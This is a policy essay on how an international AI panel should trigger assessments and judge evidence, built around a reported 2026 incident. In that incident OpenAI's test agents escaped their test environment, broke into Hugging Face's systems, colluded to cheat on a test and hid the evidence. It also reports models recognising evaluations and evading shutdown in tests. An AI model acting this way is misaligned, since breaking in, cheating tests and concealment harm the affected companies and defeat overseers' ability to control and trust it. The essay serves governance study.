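From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The Panel then had to wait for the facts to come out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
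|---|---|---|
| 13 July | The attack ends | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish technical reports | 36 |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief | 26 |

Just over half of the 70 days passed between OpenAI's first disclosure and the technical reports. The Panel may have started on the background sections during that time, so the writing may have taken longer than 26 days.

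The members drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research, according to the brief's web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. They define loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. They concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents.

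The Panel's reasoning depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and developers can often fix this by making the system more competent. A misaligned system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Making it more competent can make things worse, because it gets better at reaching that goal. The Panel put the breach in the second category because the agents worked together, without being asked, to cheat on a test and hide the evidence.

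The Panel also found that several layers of safeguards had failed at once. It noted that AI failures can spread across companies and countries, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems, and presented these approaches as options for governments rather than recommendations.

### Observation and extrapolation

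The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separated what happened in 2026 from what might happen later, and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It added in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that this uncertainty isn't evidence that the systems will stay controllable. A government can therefore accept the Panel's account of the incident without accepting any particular forecast.

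The explanation for the agents' behaviour is harder to classify. According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the Panel called their conduct malicious because they took actions they had identified as unauthorised in their written reasoning. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that such text is only plausible output given the training data and the context, so nobody should read intentions into it. The Panel explained that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour. But it also wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group, which is hard to read as shorthand.

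The concealment matters to anyone monitoring AI systems, whatever was happening inside them. A forecast of what later systems will do depends more on the cause, for which the evidence is weaker. The Panel could have labeled its causal explanation as an inference, separate from the record and the scenarios.

The press release was less careful than the brief seems to have been. It said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a broad claim to draw from one incident and some related research. News reports repeated the claim, and a dpa-AFX headline said the Panel "calls for" stronger safeguards, although the brief makes no recommendations. The headline was partly excusable because the press release quotes a Panel member saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

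### How governments and critics responded

Guterres issued a statement supporting the brief on the day it came out, and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it further. It is harder to find a government that changed a decision because of the brief. US lawmakers had acted 60 days before the Panel published. According to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, members of Congress introduced two AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the sponsors of one cited the incident.

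*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states had opened inquiries into the incident. At least one of these, Alabama's, began before the brief.

The main criticism of the Panel is that it treated a company's failure as a property of its software. Tucker and colleagues argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal in a badly secured environment, so the harmful shortcut was the logical way to reach it. They think existing corporate liability law is reason enough to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. They also call the Panel's structure opaque. Nguyen and colleagues similarly worry that talk of "rogue" agents could thwart the official inquiries.

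The criticism is fairer about the Panel's emphasis than about the content of its work. The Panel wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", and in its press release it gave overlooked security practices as the immediate lesson. It also discussed liability, though mostly the difficulties, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. But it called the agents' goals the graver concern and based most of its analysis on that judgement.

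The right response to an incident depends largely on whether a company with excellent security would have had the same problem. If the behaviour comes from training methods that all developers use, better security would contain it for a time but not remove the cause. If poor security was the only cause, ordinary regulation might be enough. Incidents at other developers don't show which explanation is correct, because the whole industry could share both the training methods and the poor security practices.

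The Panel has not published another brief since, judging by the list of publications on its website. The 21 September version is still current. In UN usage, "advance unedited" means that UN editors have not yet edited the text, so readers can infer little from the label about how much scientific review it had.

### WHO emergency committees

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a much more developed system for responding to events. It works under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. When officials find a possible international emergency on their territory, they answer four questions:

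- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must always notify WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox. WHO can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

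WHO's Director-General decides whether to convene an emergency committee, whose members come mainly from a standing roster of experts. The committee advises on whether the event meets the treaty's definition of an emergency. To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated response. The Director-General makes the final decision, so neither the committee nor the affected country has a veto. Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless WHO renews them.

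Between 2009 and 2024, Directors-General declared eight emergencies, and critics have accused WHO of acting both too early and too late. The 2009 influenza pandemic turned out milder than many had feared. WHO kept the committee members' names secret while that emergency lasted, which made accusations of industry influence harder to answer. In 2014, it declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. The committee did not recommend declaring an emergency over a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo until its fourth meeting on the outbreak, in July 2019.

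Clear criteria don't remove disagreement. The World Health Organization's committee on COVID-19 was divided on 23 January 2020 over whether the outbreak was an international emergency, but agreed a week later that it was. In 2022 committee members could not agree about mpox, and the Director-General declared an emergency anyway.

WHO can convene an emergency committee without declaring an emergency. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never recommended a declaration. WHO published a statement after each meeting, so governments could see that the committee had reviewed the evidence and why it had decided against a declaration. The UN Panel has no equivalent, so when it doesn't publish a brief on an incident, outsiders can't tell whether its members considered the incident unimportant, lacked evidence or were busy.

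The duty to notify would be harder to copy. Health ministries usually hold the data on an outbreak, but the records of an AI test belong to the developer. Governments could pass on this information only if they had first required companies to report it. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

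### Living reviews

Another approach, used in medicine, is the living systematic review, which researchers update as new studies appear. As in any systematic review, they search for all the studies on a question, judge their quality and combine the results. A living review suits questions that matter to decision-makers, where the existing evidence is uncertain and new research is likely to change the answer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups maintained living reviews of possible treatments.

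Teams that maintain a living review search for new studies at fixed intervals, often every month. If they find nothing new, they record the date of the search. If they find a small study that agrees with the rest, they can note it and wait. They revise the review promptly when new evidence would change the conclusion, the estimated size of an effect or how confident readers should be in it. They can retire the review once the answer is settled or new studies stop appearing.

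Frequent updating raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test for an effect each time new data come in, accepting a 5% chance of a false positive on each test. After ten equally spaced tests of the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each test. An AI panel that watched dozens of indicators every month would have a similar problem and need a similar correction.

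The rule is attractive because a finding can trigger an update even if it has had no press coverage. For example, a large new study could justify a brief if it explained why the two studies of jobs in the UN Panel's July report disagree. The Panel has said it will update its report progressively through the year, but it has not published rules for deciding when.

### Four triggers compared

An international body could start an assessment when an incident is severe enough, when AI systems cross a capability threshold, when a developer releases a major model, or when states ask for one. The incidents reported between June and September 2026 give a rough idea of how much work each trigger would create.

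Incidents are already hard to count. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has at least three entries on the Hugging Face breach, so a trigger based on the number of entries would have counted that breach at least three times. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) both date from July. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), from August, groups the breach with incidents involving models from Meta and Anthropic. Software writes these summaries, and the OECD says that they don't represent its official views.

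The table counts each developer once. The result is a minimum, because a developer may have had several separate incidents.

| Trigger | Test used here | Briefs required, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident severity | An AI system enters an outside organisation's systems without permission | At least 3, or 1 if the Panel combined them |
| Capability threshold | A system does something on an agreed list for the first time | 0, because states had agreed no list; 1 if it had included an unaided break-in |
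| Major model release | A developer releases a new leading model | 0 because of these incidents, plus 1 for every release |
| Request from states | At least 20 states ask the Panel for a brief | 0, or 1 if a declaration in September had counted as a request |

A severity trigger fits these events best, but it needs a finer test than the one in the table. WHO's four questions would work fairly well if adapted. The Panel could ask whether the harm was serious, whether the behaviour was unexpected, whether the same thing could happen with other developers' systems, and whether it could cross borders. For the Hugging Face breach, the last three answers are yes. The first is debatable, since Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. Two positive answers could oblige the Panel to decide whether to write a brief and to publish that decision.

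A release trigger would have missed the breach. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), the models under test included an advanced internal prototype, so the danger appeared before a release could have triggered an assessment. A release trigger could also create a lot of work. If five developers each released one major model in these four months, and each brief took 26 days, the Panel would need 130 days of writing in a 122-day period.

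### The September declaration and capability thresholds

On the day the Panel published its brief, a group of leaders called for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The initiative came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026), though news reports often describe the call as a declaration by 22 countries.

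The signatories also called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They didn't mention the Panel or its brief. The call isn't binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Among the sponsors, Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, while Støre wants the G7 and G20 to take up the subject, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview with Politico.

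The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American, so the signatories would have trouble finding out that a threshold had been crossed unless the companies or the US government told them.

They would also have to decide how certain a measurement must be. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. If the threshold were 40 hours, a working week, a rule based on the top of the range would have convened states that month, while one based on the central estimate would not. Using the top of the range gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. It also rewards poor measurement, since a wider range crosses any threshold sooner.

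A threshold is useless once nobody can measure the capability. Only three months later, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. States could agree in advance that losing the ability to measure a capability counts as crossing the threshold, which would at least bring them together to discuss what to do.

### What can go wrong

News coverage can determine which incidents a panel assesses. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, and Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel chose this incident over others for its first brief. There were good reasons to choose it, including unusually detailed technical reports. A panel should publish its selection criteria beforehand and apply them in writing to each candidate incident, including those it rejects. It would still notice famous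 incidents first, but outsiders could challenge its choices.

Harms that build up slowly have no single event that would prompt an emergency meeting. The students in Türkiye who did worse after relying on a chatbot would not have appeared in an incident database, and neither would a gradual fall in hiring. For these harms, the Panel could follow the living review's rule and write a brief when new evidence changes a conclusion. If it can write three or four briefs a year, it could reserve one for a slow-building harm, so that a run of security breaches doesn't take up all its time.

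Companies control many of the facts. Three days after its first disclosure, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the details scary and the limits of the outside investigation "terrifying". They also note that an OpenAI team had seen an early sign of the activity in late May.

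The Panel can't compel anyone to answer its questions, but it could set itself a deadline. Thirty days after an incident becomes public, say, it could publish what is known, the questions it has put to the company, and any replies, so that readers could see which questions went unanswered. Governments could go further and require developers to report serious incidents, including those during testing. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that harsh rules could backfire if companies hid problems for fear of punishment or a forced shutdown. A reporting law could address this by treating prompt disclosure more leniently than concealment, while leaving companies liable for the harm itself.

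A short timetable also leaves little time for review. Five outside researchers commented on the Safety Report's first Key Update, and a standing roster would let the Panel find that many within a day or two. A week of outside review would have lengthened the 70 days by a tenth, but it might also have lost the brief its audience, because the Panel published as world leaders gathered in New York. When a date matters that much, the Panel could publish the factual account first and hold back the explanation and the scenarios until reviewers have seen them. The next annual report should then state which of the brief's findings still hold, since readers who saw the headline are unlikely to check a web page for later versions.

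Finally, repeated alarms lose their force. WHO's emergency over polio, declared in 2014, stayed in place for more than a decade, long after most people had stopped thinking of it as one. WHO also had only one level of alarm until 2025, so a contained outbreak and a global pandemic received the same label. Amended rules that came into force that year added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The UN Panel could grade its briefs in a similar way, from a notice that it is watching something to a warning that states need to meet. Each warning should expire after a few months unless the members renew it with new evidence, and they should announce when they no longer consider it justified.

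## Which evidence an assessment should accept

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek posted a paper about R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September. Peer review improved the paper, because the reviewers persuaded DeepSeek to say more about its training data and the model's safety. But the *Nature* version came eight months after the first, long enough for time horizons to double twice at the fast rate. An assessment that accepted only journal articles would have left out R1 for most of the year in which other developers adopted similar methods.

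Much of the newest evidence on AI never reaches a journal. Researchers post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Developers publish system cards, their own reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests, and keep other test results private. Assessors need these kinds of evidence to stay up to date, but will repeat mistakes and advertising if they accept them uncritically. The best approach is probably to accept many kinds of source but limit the claims each kind may support.

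### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem, called the "evidence dilemma", because the technology changes faster than evidence about it accumulates. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, acting early may entrench a rule that doesn't work or even does harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Safety Report for the dilemma, but the Panel's own definition stresses the danger of acting too late and leaves out the harm a bad early rule could do. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests more realistic tests, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release.

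The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities robust, but for risks from future capabilities they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. An assessor can therefore set a strict evidence standard for deepfakes. Applying the same standard to loss of control might leave that chapter empty, and a minister could easily take this to mean that the risk is low.

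### What the rules say

In the interim report and the first full edition of the Safety Report, Bengio's team listed six signs of a high-quality source. Such a source makes an original contribution, represents earlier research accurately, discusses objections in good faith, explains its methods, states their limits, and has influenced other scientists. A careful preprint can show the first five signs as soon as it is posted, but the sixth favours older papers and famous laboratories.

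None of the six covers who paid for the work. The team partly addresses this by putting an asterisk on references from AI companies and on preprints with at least half of their authors at such companies. The asterisk appears in the text as well as the reference list, so readers can see when a paragraph rests on company claims. In the second edition's table of example systems, 11 of the 12 language systems have an asterisk. The exception is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built.

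The July report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contains no comparable criteria. The Panel promises to use "the best available evidence" and to evaluate data without undue optimism or pessimism, and says it had full discretion over the content. Its members met in person for three days and online more than 60 times, so they may have agreed on working rules. Publishing any such rules would let outsiders check whether the members followed them.

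The IPCC has the most detailed rules. It gives priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists but regards other sources as crucial, according to its *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025). Authors who use other sources take on extra responsibility for their quality. Under IPCC procedures, they may cite reports from governments, companies and research institutes but must check each one first. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and authors may not use blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications.

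An AI body couldn't copy the ban on blogs. METR announced its time-horizon results in a blog post, which the UN Panel cites alongside the later conference paper. Checking whether a post gives its data and methods makes more sense than rejecting it for being on a blog.

The IPCC has also considered using local and Indigenous knowledge and practitioners' experience, although it had not worked out how to assess them. An AI body has a similar reason to look beyond journals, because the UN Panel says that research on AI's economic effects concentrates on rich countries, large firms and formal work. Nurses and teachers in other settings may know how an AI tool fails there long before anyone runs a trial. Their accounts can't establish how common a failure is, but assessors can use them to decide what to look for and which studies to request.

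The IPCC's proposals also include the systematic review, in which researchers decide in advance how to search for and select studies. Some IPCC author teams have refused to use it, partly because choosing the question and the studies is still subjective. It is, but readers can at least see those choices and object to them.

### What two chapters cite

The table classifies the works that enter the UN Panel's reference list with two of its seven domain chapters, counting repeated entries once.

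| Type of source, as cited | Governance | Health, education and farming |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 3 | 15 |
| Preprints | 18 | 1 |
| Working and workshop papers | 1 | 1 |
| Books and book chapters | 1 | 1 |
| Companies and consultancies | 6 | 1 |
| Institutes, charities and foundations | 6 | 1 |
| Governments and international organisations | 0 | 5 |
| Press | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **35** | **26** |

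Journal articles make up 58% of the works in the chapter on health, education and farming, but only 9% of those in the governance chapter. Eight of the 18 preprints in the governance chapter are developers' reports on their own models. These reports and the six company pages make up 40% of that chapter's new sources.

All 14 come from a box that mostly covers the history of open-source AI, and a developer's announcement is a reasonable source for the fact that a model exists. The rest of the chapter adds 15 works. Nine are preprints and only one is a journal article, about doctors losing skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. A rule that allowed only journal articles would remove 11 of the 26 works in the health chapter and 32 of the 35 in the governance chapter.

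The count also understates how much review the sources have had, because authors often cite a preprint after a reviewed version has come out. The Panel does this with DeepSeek's paper on R1. It cites the trial of AI tutoring in Türkiye as a journal article in one chapter and as the 2024 working paper in another. Just before publishing, an assessment team could look for the most thoroughly checked version of each source.

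The IPCC's 2001 climate report followed a similar pattern, citing proportionally fewer journal articles as the subject moved from nature to policy. Bjurström and Polk counted its references and found that journal articles made up 84% in the volume on physical science, 59% in the one on impacts and 36% in the one on cutting emissions. The share in the UN Panel's governance chapter is far below even 36%.

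### The Himalayan glacier error

In its 2007 report on climate impacts, the IPCC stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. That article relied on remarks by an Indian glaciologist, not on a published study. Someone may also have mixed up the digits of 2350, the year a 1996 paper gave for a severe shrinking of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions.

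A table in the same part of the report contained another mistake. It listed a glacier that had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years and gave the rate as 135 metres a year, apparently because someone had divided by 21 instead of 121. The correct rate is 23 metres a year.

The date survived two rounds of review even though reviewers questioned the passage. In late 2009 the Indian government published a paper that disputed claims of unusually rapid melting, and the IPCC's chair dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. The episode damaged trust in the whole assessment, even though the error had never been in the summary for policymakers and the glaciers are shrinking.

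The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall. The IPCC already required authors to assess unreviewed sources critically and label them in the reference list, but authors had not done so consistently. The committee asked for clearer guidance, a list of unacceptable sources, proper labels, and a stronger role for review editors, who check that authors respond to comments.

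The IPCC adopted most of this, including the list of unacceptable sources. It also introduced a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. But it kept a single reference list without the labels, which was a missed opportunity. The Safety Report's asterisks show that labelling is practical even with a long reference list.

Banning grey literature would have stopped the glacier error, but so would following the citation back to its origin, which might have taken an afternoon. The UN Panel's first report has some passages that would benefit from the same treatment:

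- In the body of the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that automated laboratories produced over ten times as much data in materials research. In the executive summary, this has become a tenfold increase in the speed of discovery. More data doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.
- It says that an AI health assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a foreign rival, without naming either. Its only source is a trade magazine's article about a product from the Russian company Sber.
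- Two entries on African languages in healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong.

None of these is nearly as important as the glacier error, but the tenfold claim is in the summary, the part most officials will read.

Checking every reference in a large assessment is feasible. The second Safety Report has 1,451 references, according to the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute. At half an hour each, checking them all would take about 726 hours, or 22 hours for each of the 33 writers. A team that couldn't spare three days per writer could start with the claims in its summary. Someone who didn't write the passage should do each check, since an author is likely to misread a source the same way twice.

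### Six kinds of evidence

The standard a source must meet depends on the claim it supports. One well-documented laboratory run is enough to establish that an AI system can evade a shutdown instruction, but not to establish how often systems do so in ordinary use. The table lists the minimum an assessor should ask for before relying on each kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weaknesses | Minimum information |
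|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | How systems compare on fixed tasks | Models may have seen the answers in training | Versions of model and test, computing power, number of attempts, who paid |
| Developer evaluations | What unreleased systems can do | The developer chooses the tests and the results to publish | All tests run, number of runs, whether safeguards were on |
| Independent evaluations | Whether outsiders reach the same result | Little time and limited access | Type and length of access, funding, who approved the text |
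| Incident reports | That a harm has happened outside the laboratory | Unknown share of incidents reported, duplicates | How it came to light, who verified it, how many people use the system |
| Field studies | Effects on real people and firms | Small or unusual samples, old systems | Sample, comparison group, name and date of the system |
| Expert forecasts | What informed people expect | Loose wording, unknown accuracy | Exact question, who answered, their past accuracy |

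A benchmark score is almost impossible to interpret without details of how the test was run and how the developer was involved in the benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which runs the test, got about 10% with the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April. The released model was different, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two organizations had used different sets of problems. OpenAI had also funded the test and had access to most of the problems, which Epoch AI did not disclose until the o3 announcement.

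Researchers can check whether a model has memorised a test by writing a new one of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading ones did about equally well on both. Memorisation had therefore raised some models' scores, but it couldn't explain the best results.

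**Developer evaluations.** Selective disclosure can mislead even when every published number is correct. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of *s*, the highest score would have been about 2*s* above the variants' true level on average. An assessor who sees only the highest score can't correct for this.

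Models can also recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025), which the UN Panel cites, tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that such behaviour became more common during 2025. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so developers should say how they looked for signs that the model recognised the test.

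Even an honestly run test with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model passes all 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million uses a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 daily failures.

Independent evaluations reduce conflicts of interest but don't always remove them. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. This arrangement may have been worthwhile because it let METR use confidential information. METR was right to disclose it because readers needed to know.

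The number of incident reports depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm, and what share of the harm anyone reports. If use doubles and the share reported rises by half, reports triple even though AI has become no more dangerous. Counts can also fall far short of the scale of the harm. The Panel says that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed over 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. It also cites an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised deepfakes. These figures measure different things, but a government that had only the first would badly misjudge the problem.

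METR ran a field trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Assessors should therefore be somewhat suspicious of surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them. The trial was small and used AI systems that are now old. When METR tried to repeat it, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made a fair comparison harder.

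**Expert forecasts.** The second Safety Report uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios. Small changes in wording can greatly change what a forecast means. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a median forecast of 1.2% a year for the United States by 2030. In the main text, this is AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in a footnote it is productivity growth from all causes. US productivity has often grown at about that rate without AI, so the forecast implies a dramatic change only if the main text's definition is correct.

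### Company data and trusted intermediaries

Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim Safety Report relied only on published sources and had no way to take in confidential material. They also warned that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could affect which data companies choose to share. A panel that only asks developers for their files may therefore get a selection that makes the developers look good.

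Some evidence is available only from inside a company. For example, researchers can train a program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that outsiders can check this on a closed model only if the developer gives trusted evaluators deeper access.

Air pollution research offers a precedent. In the 1990s US regulators relied on a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which receives its core funding from the US government and carmakers. The institute hired an independent team, which reanalysed the data and confirmed the main findings in 2000 without the critics or regulators having to see anyone's medical records.

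An AI panel could use an intermediary in much the same way:

1. The panel publishes a question, such as how often a model's safeguards fail in real use.
2. An independent laboratory agrees on the method with the panel, and the developer gives it access.
3. The laboratory runs the analysis inside the company's systems.
4. It publishes the method, the result, and a description of anything it has withheld.
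5. The panel cites the result with a label saying that outsiders can't reproduce it.

The developer could object to releasing specific secrets, but it shouldn't be able to block an unwelcome result. METR's investigation of Anthropic came fairly close to this arrangement, except that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind a central figure. A panel could report such a figure, but no main finding should depend on it alone.

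The UN Panel's members couldn't easily do this work. One of them is a Google DeepMind executive, and rival companies would be unlikely to share secrets with her colleagues without guarantees. The technical arrangements also need work. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "secure evaluation infrastructure" in its section on risk assessment.

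Refusing all confidential data would be simpler and look more rigorous. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried something like this with a rule that gave less weight to important studies whose data outsiders could not check. Critics called it an attack on health research like the Harvard study. A court struck down the rule on legal grounds in 2021, within weeks of its completion.

### How much proof governments should want

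Accepting a source doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and colleagues called for AI policy to rest on better scientific understanding. Several of them had also helped argue that regulators should look at marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a would-be attacker can learn from a chatbot only what a library would provide, restricting the chatbot has drawbacks and little benefit.

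Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof favours inaction. Companies hold much of the evidence, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are already visible and measurable. A risk may therefore lack evidence because nobody has been able to study it. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, model registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

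The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that today's calls for evidence are insincere. Many come from academics with no product to protect. Reporting rules are also a burden, especially for small developers, and can produce reports that no one reads.

A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let *C* be the cost of a rule if the risk turns out not to exist, *H* the net cost of having no rule if the risk is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. A government that wants to minimise expected costs should act when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

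*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

If the harm would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary rule, the government should act whenever the probability of harm is above 10%. Waiting until it is 95% sure of the harm makes sense only if an unnecessary rule would be 19 times as bad as the harm. A ban on a useful product might be that bad, but a duty to report serious incidents is very unlikely to be.

Sceptics can answer that nobody knows *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a tested theory to work from. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions. If a rule's threshold were 1%, the two groups would give opposite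 advice. Casper and colleagues could reply that such uncertainty makes rules that produce evidence more valuable. That seems right, though it doesn't justify stricter measures in the meantime.

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues also recommended policies that generate evidence, including disclosure by developers and legal protection for outside researchers. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group of the second Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Their involvement may help explain why that report's version of the evidence dilemma includes the downsides of acting too early as well as too late.

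Governments should set their own thresholds, because the right threshold depends on how much each society minds the two kinds of mistake. Assessors can estimate the quantities and say how weak the estimates are. They shouldn't exclude every risk that lacks a journal article, because that would inadvertently set the threshold for governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handles this well in its passage on biological misuse by non-state actors. It reports studies in which AI lowers the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, and says that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. A health ministry could reasonably use that passage to justify paying for better studies or disease surveillance, even if it thought the evidence too weak to justify restricting the models.

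## How to state confidence and disagreement

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims in its passage on biological misuse that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but it cites no study there for the claim and doesn't say how sure its members are of it. One minister could read the claim as settled fact and another as a tentative finding from a few laboratories. Other scientific bodies reduce this problem with calibrated language, a fixed set of terms for confidence or probability, each with a stated meaning.

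### The IPCC's two scales

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors separate scales for confidence and likelihood.

Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. These levels aren't probabilities, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80%. Two teams with the same ratings may choose different levels. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors give only the two ratings.

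Likelihood is a probability, which authors may take from statistics, models or expert judgement:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
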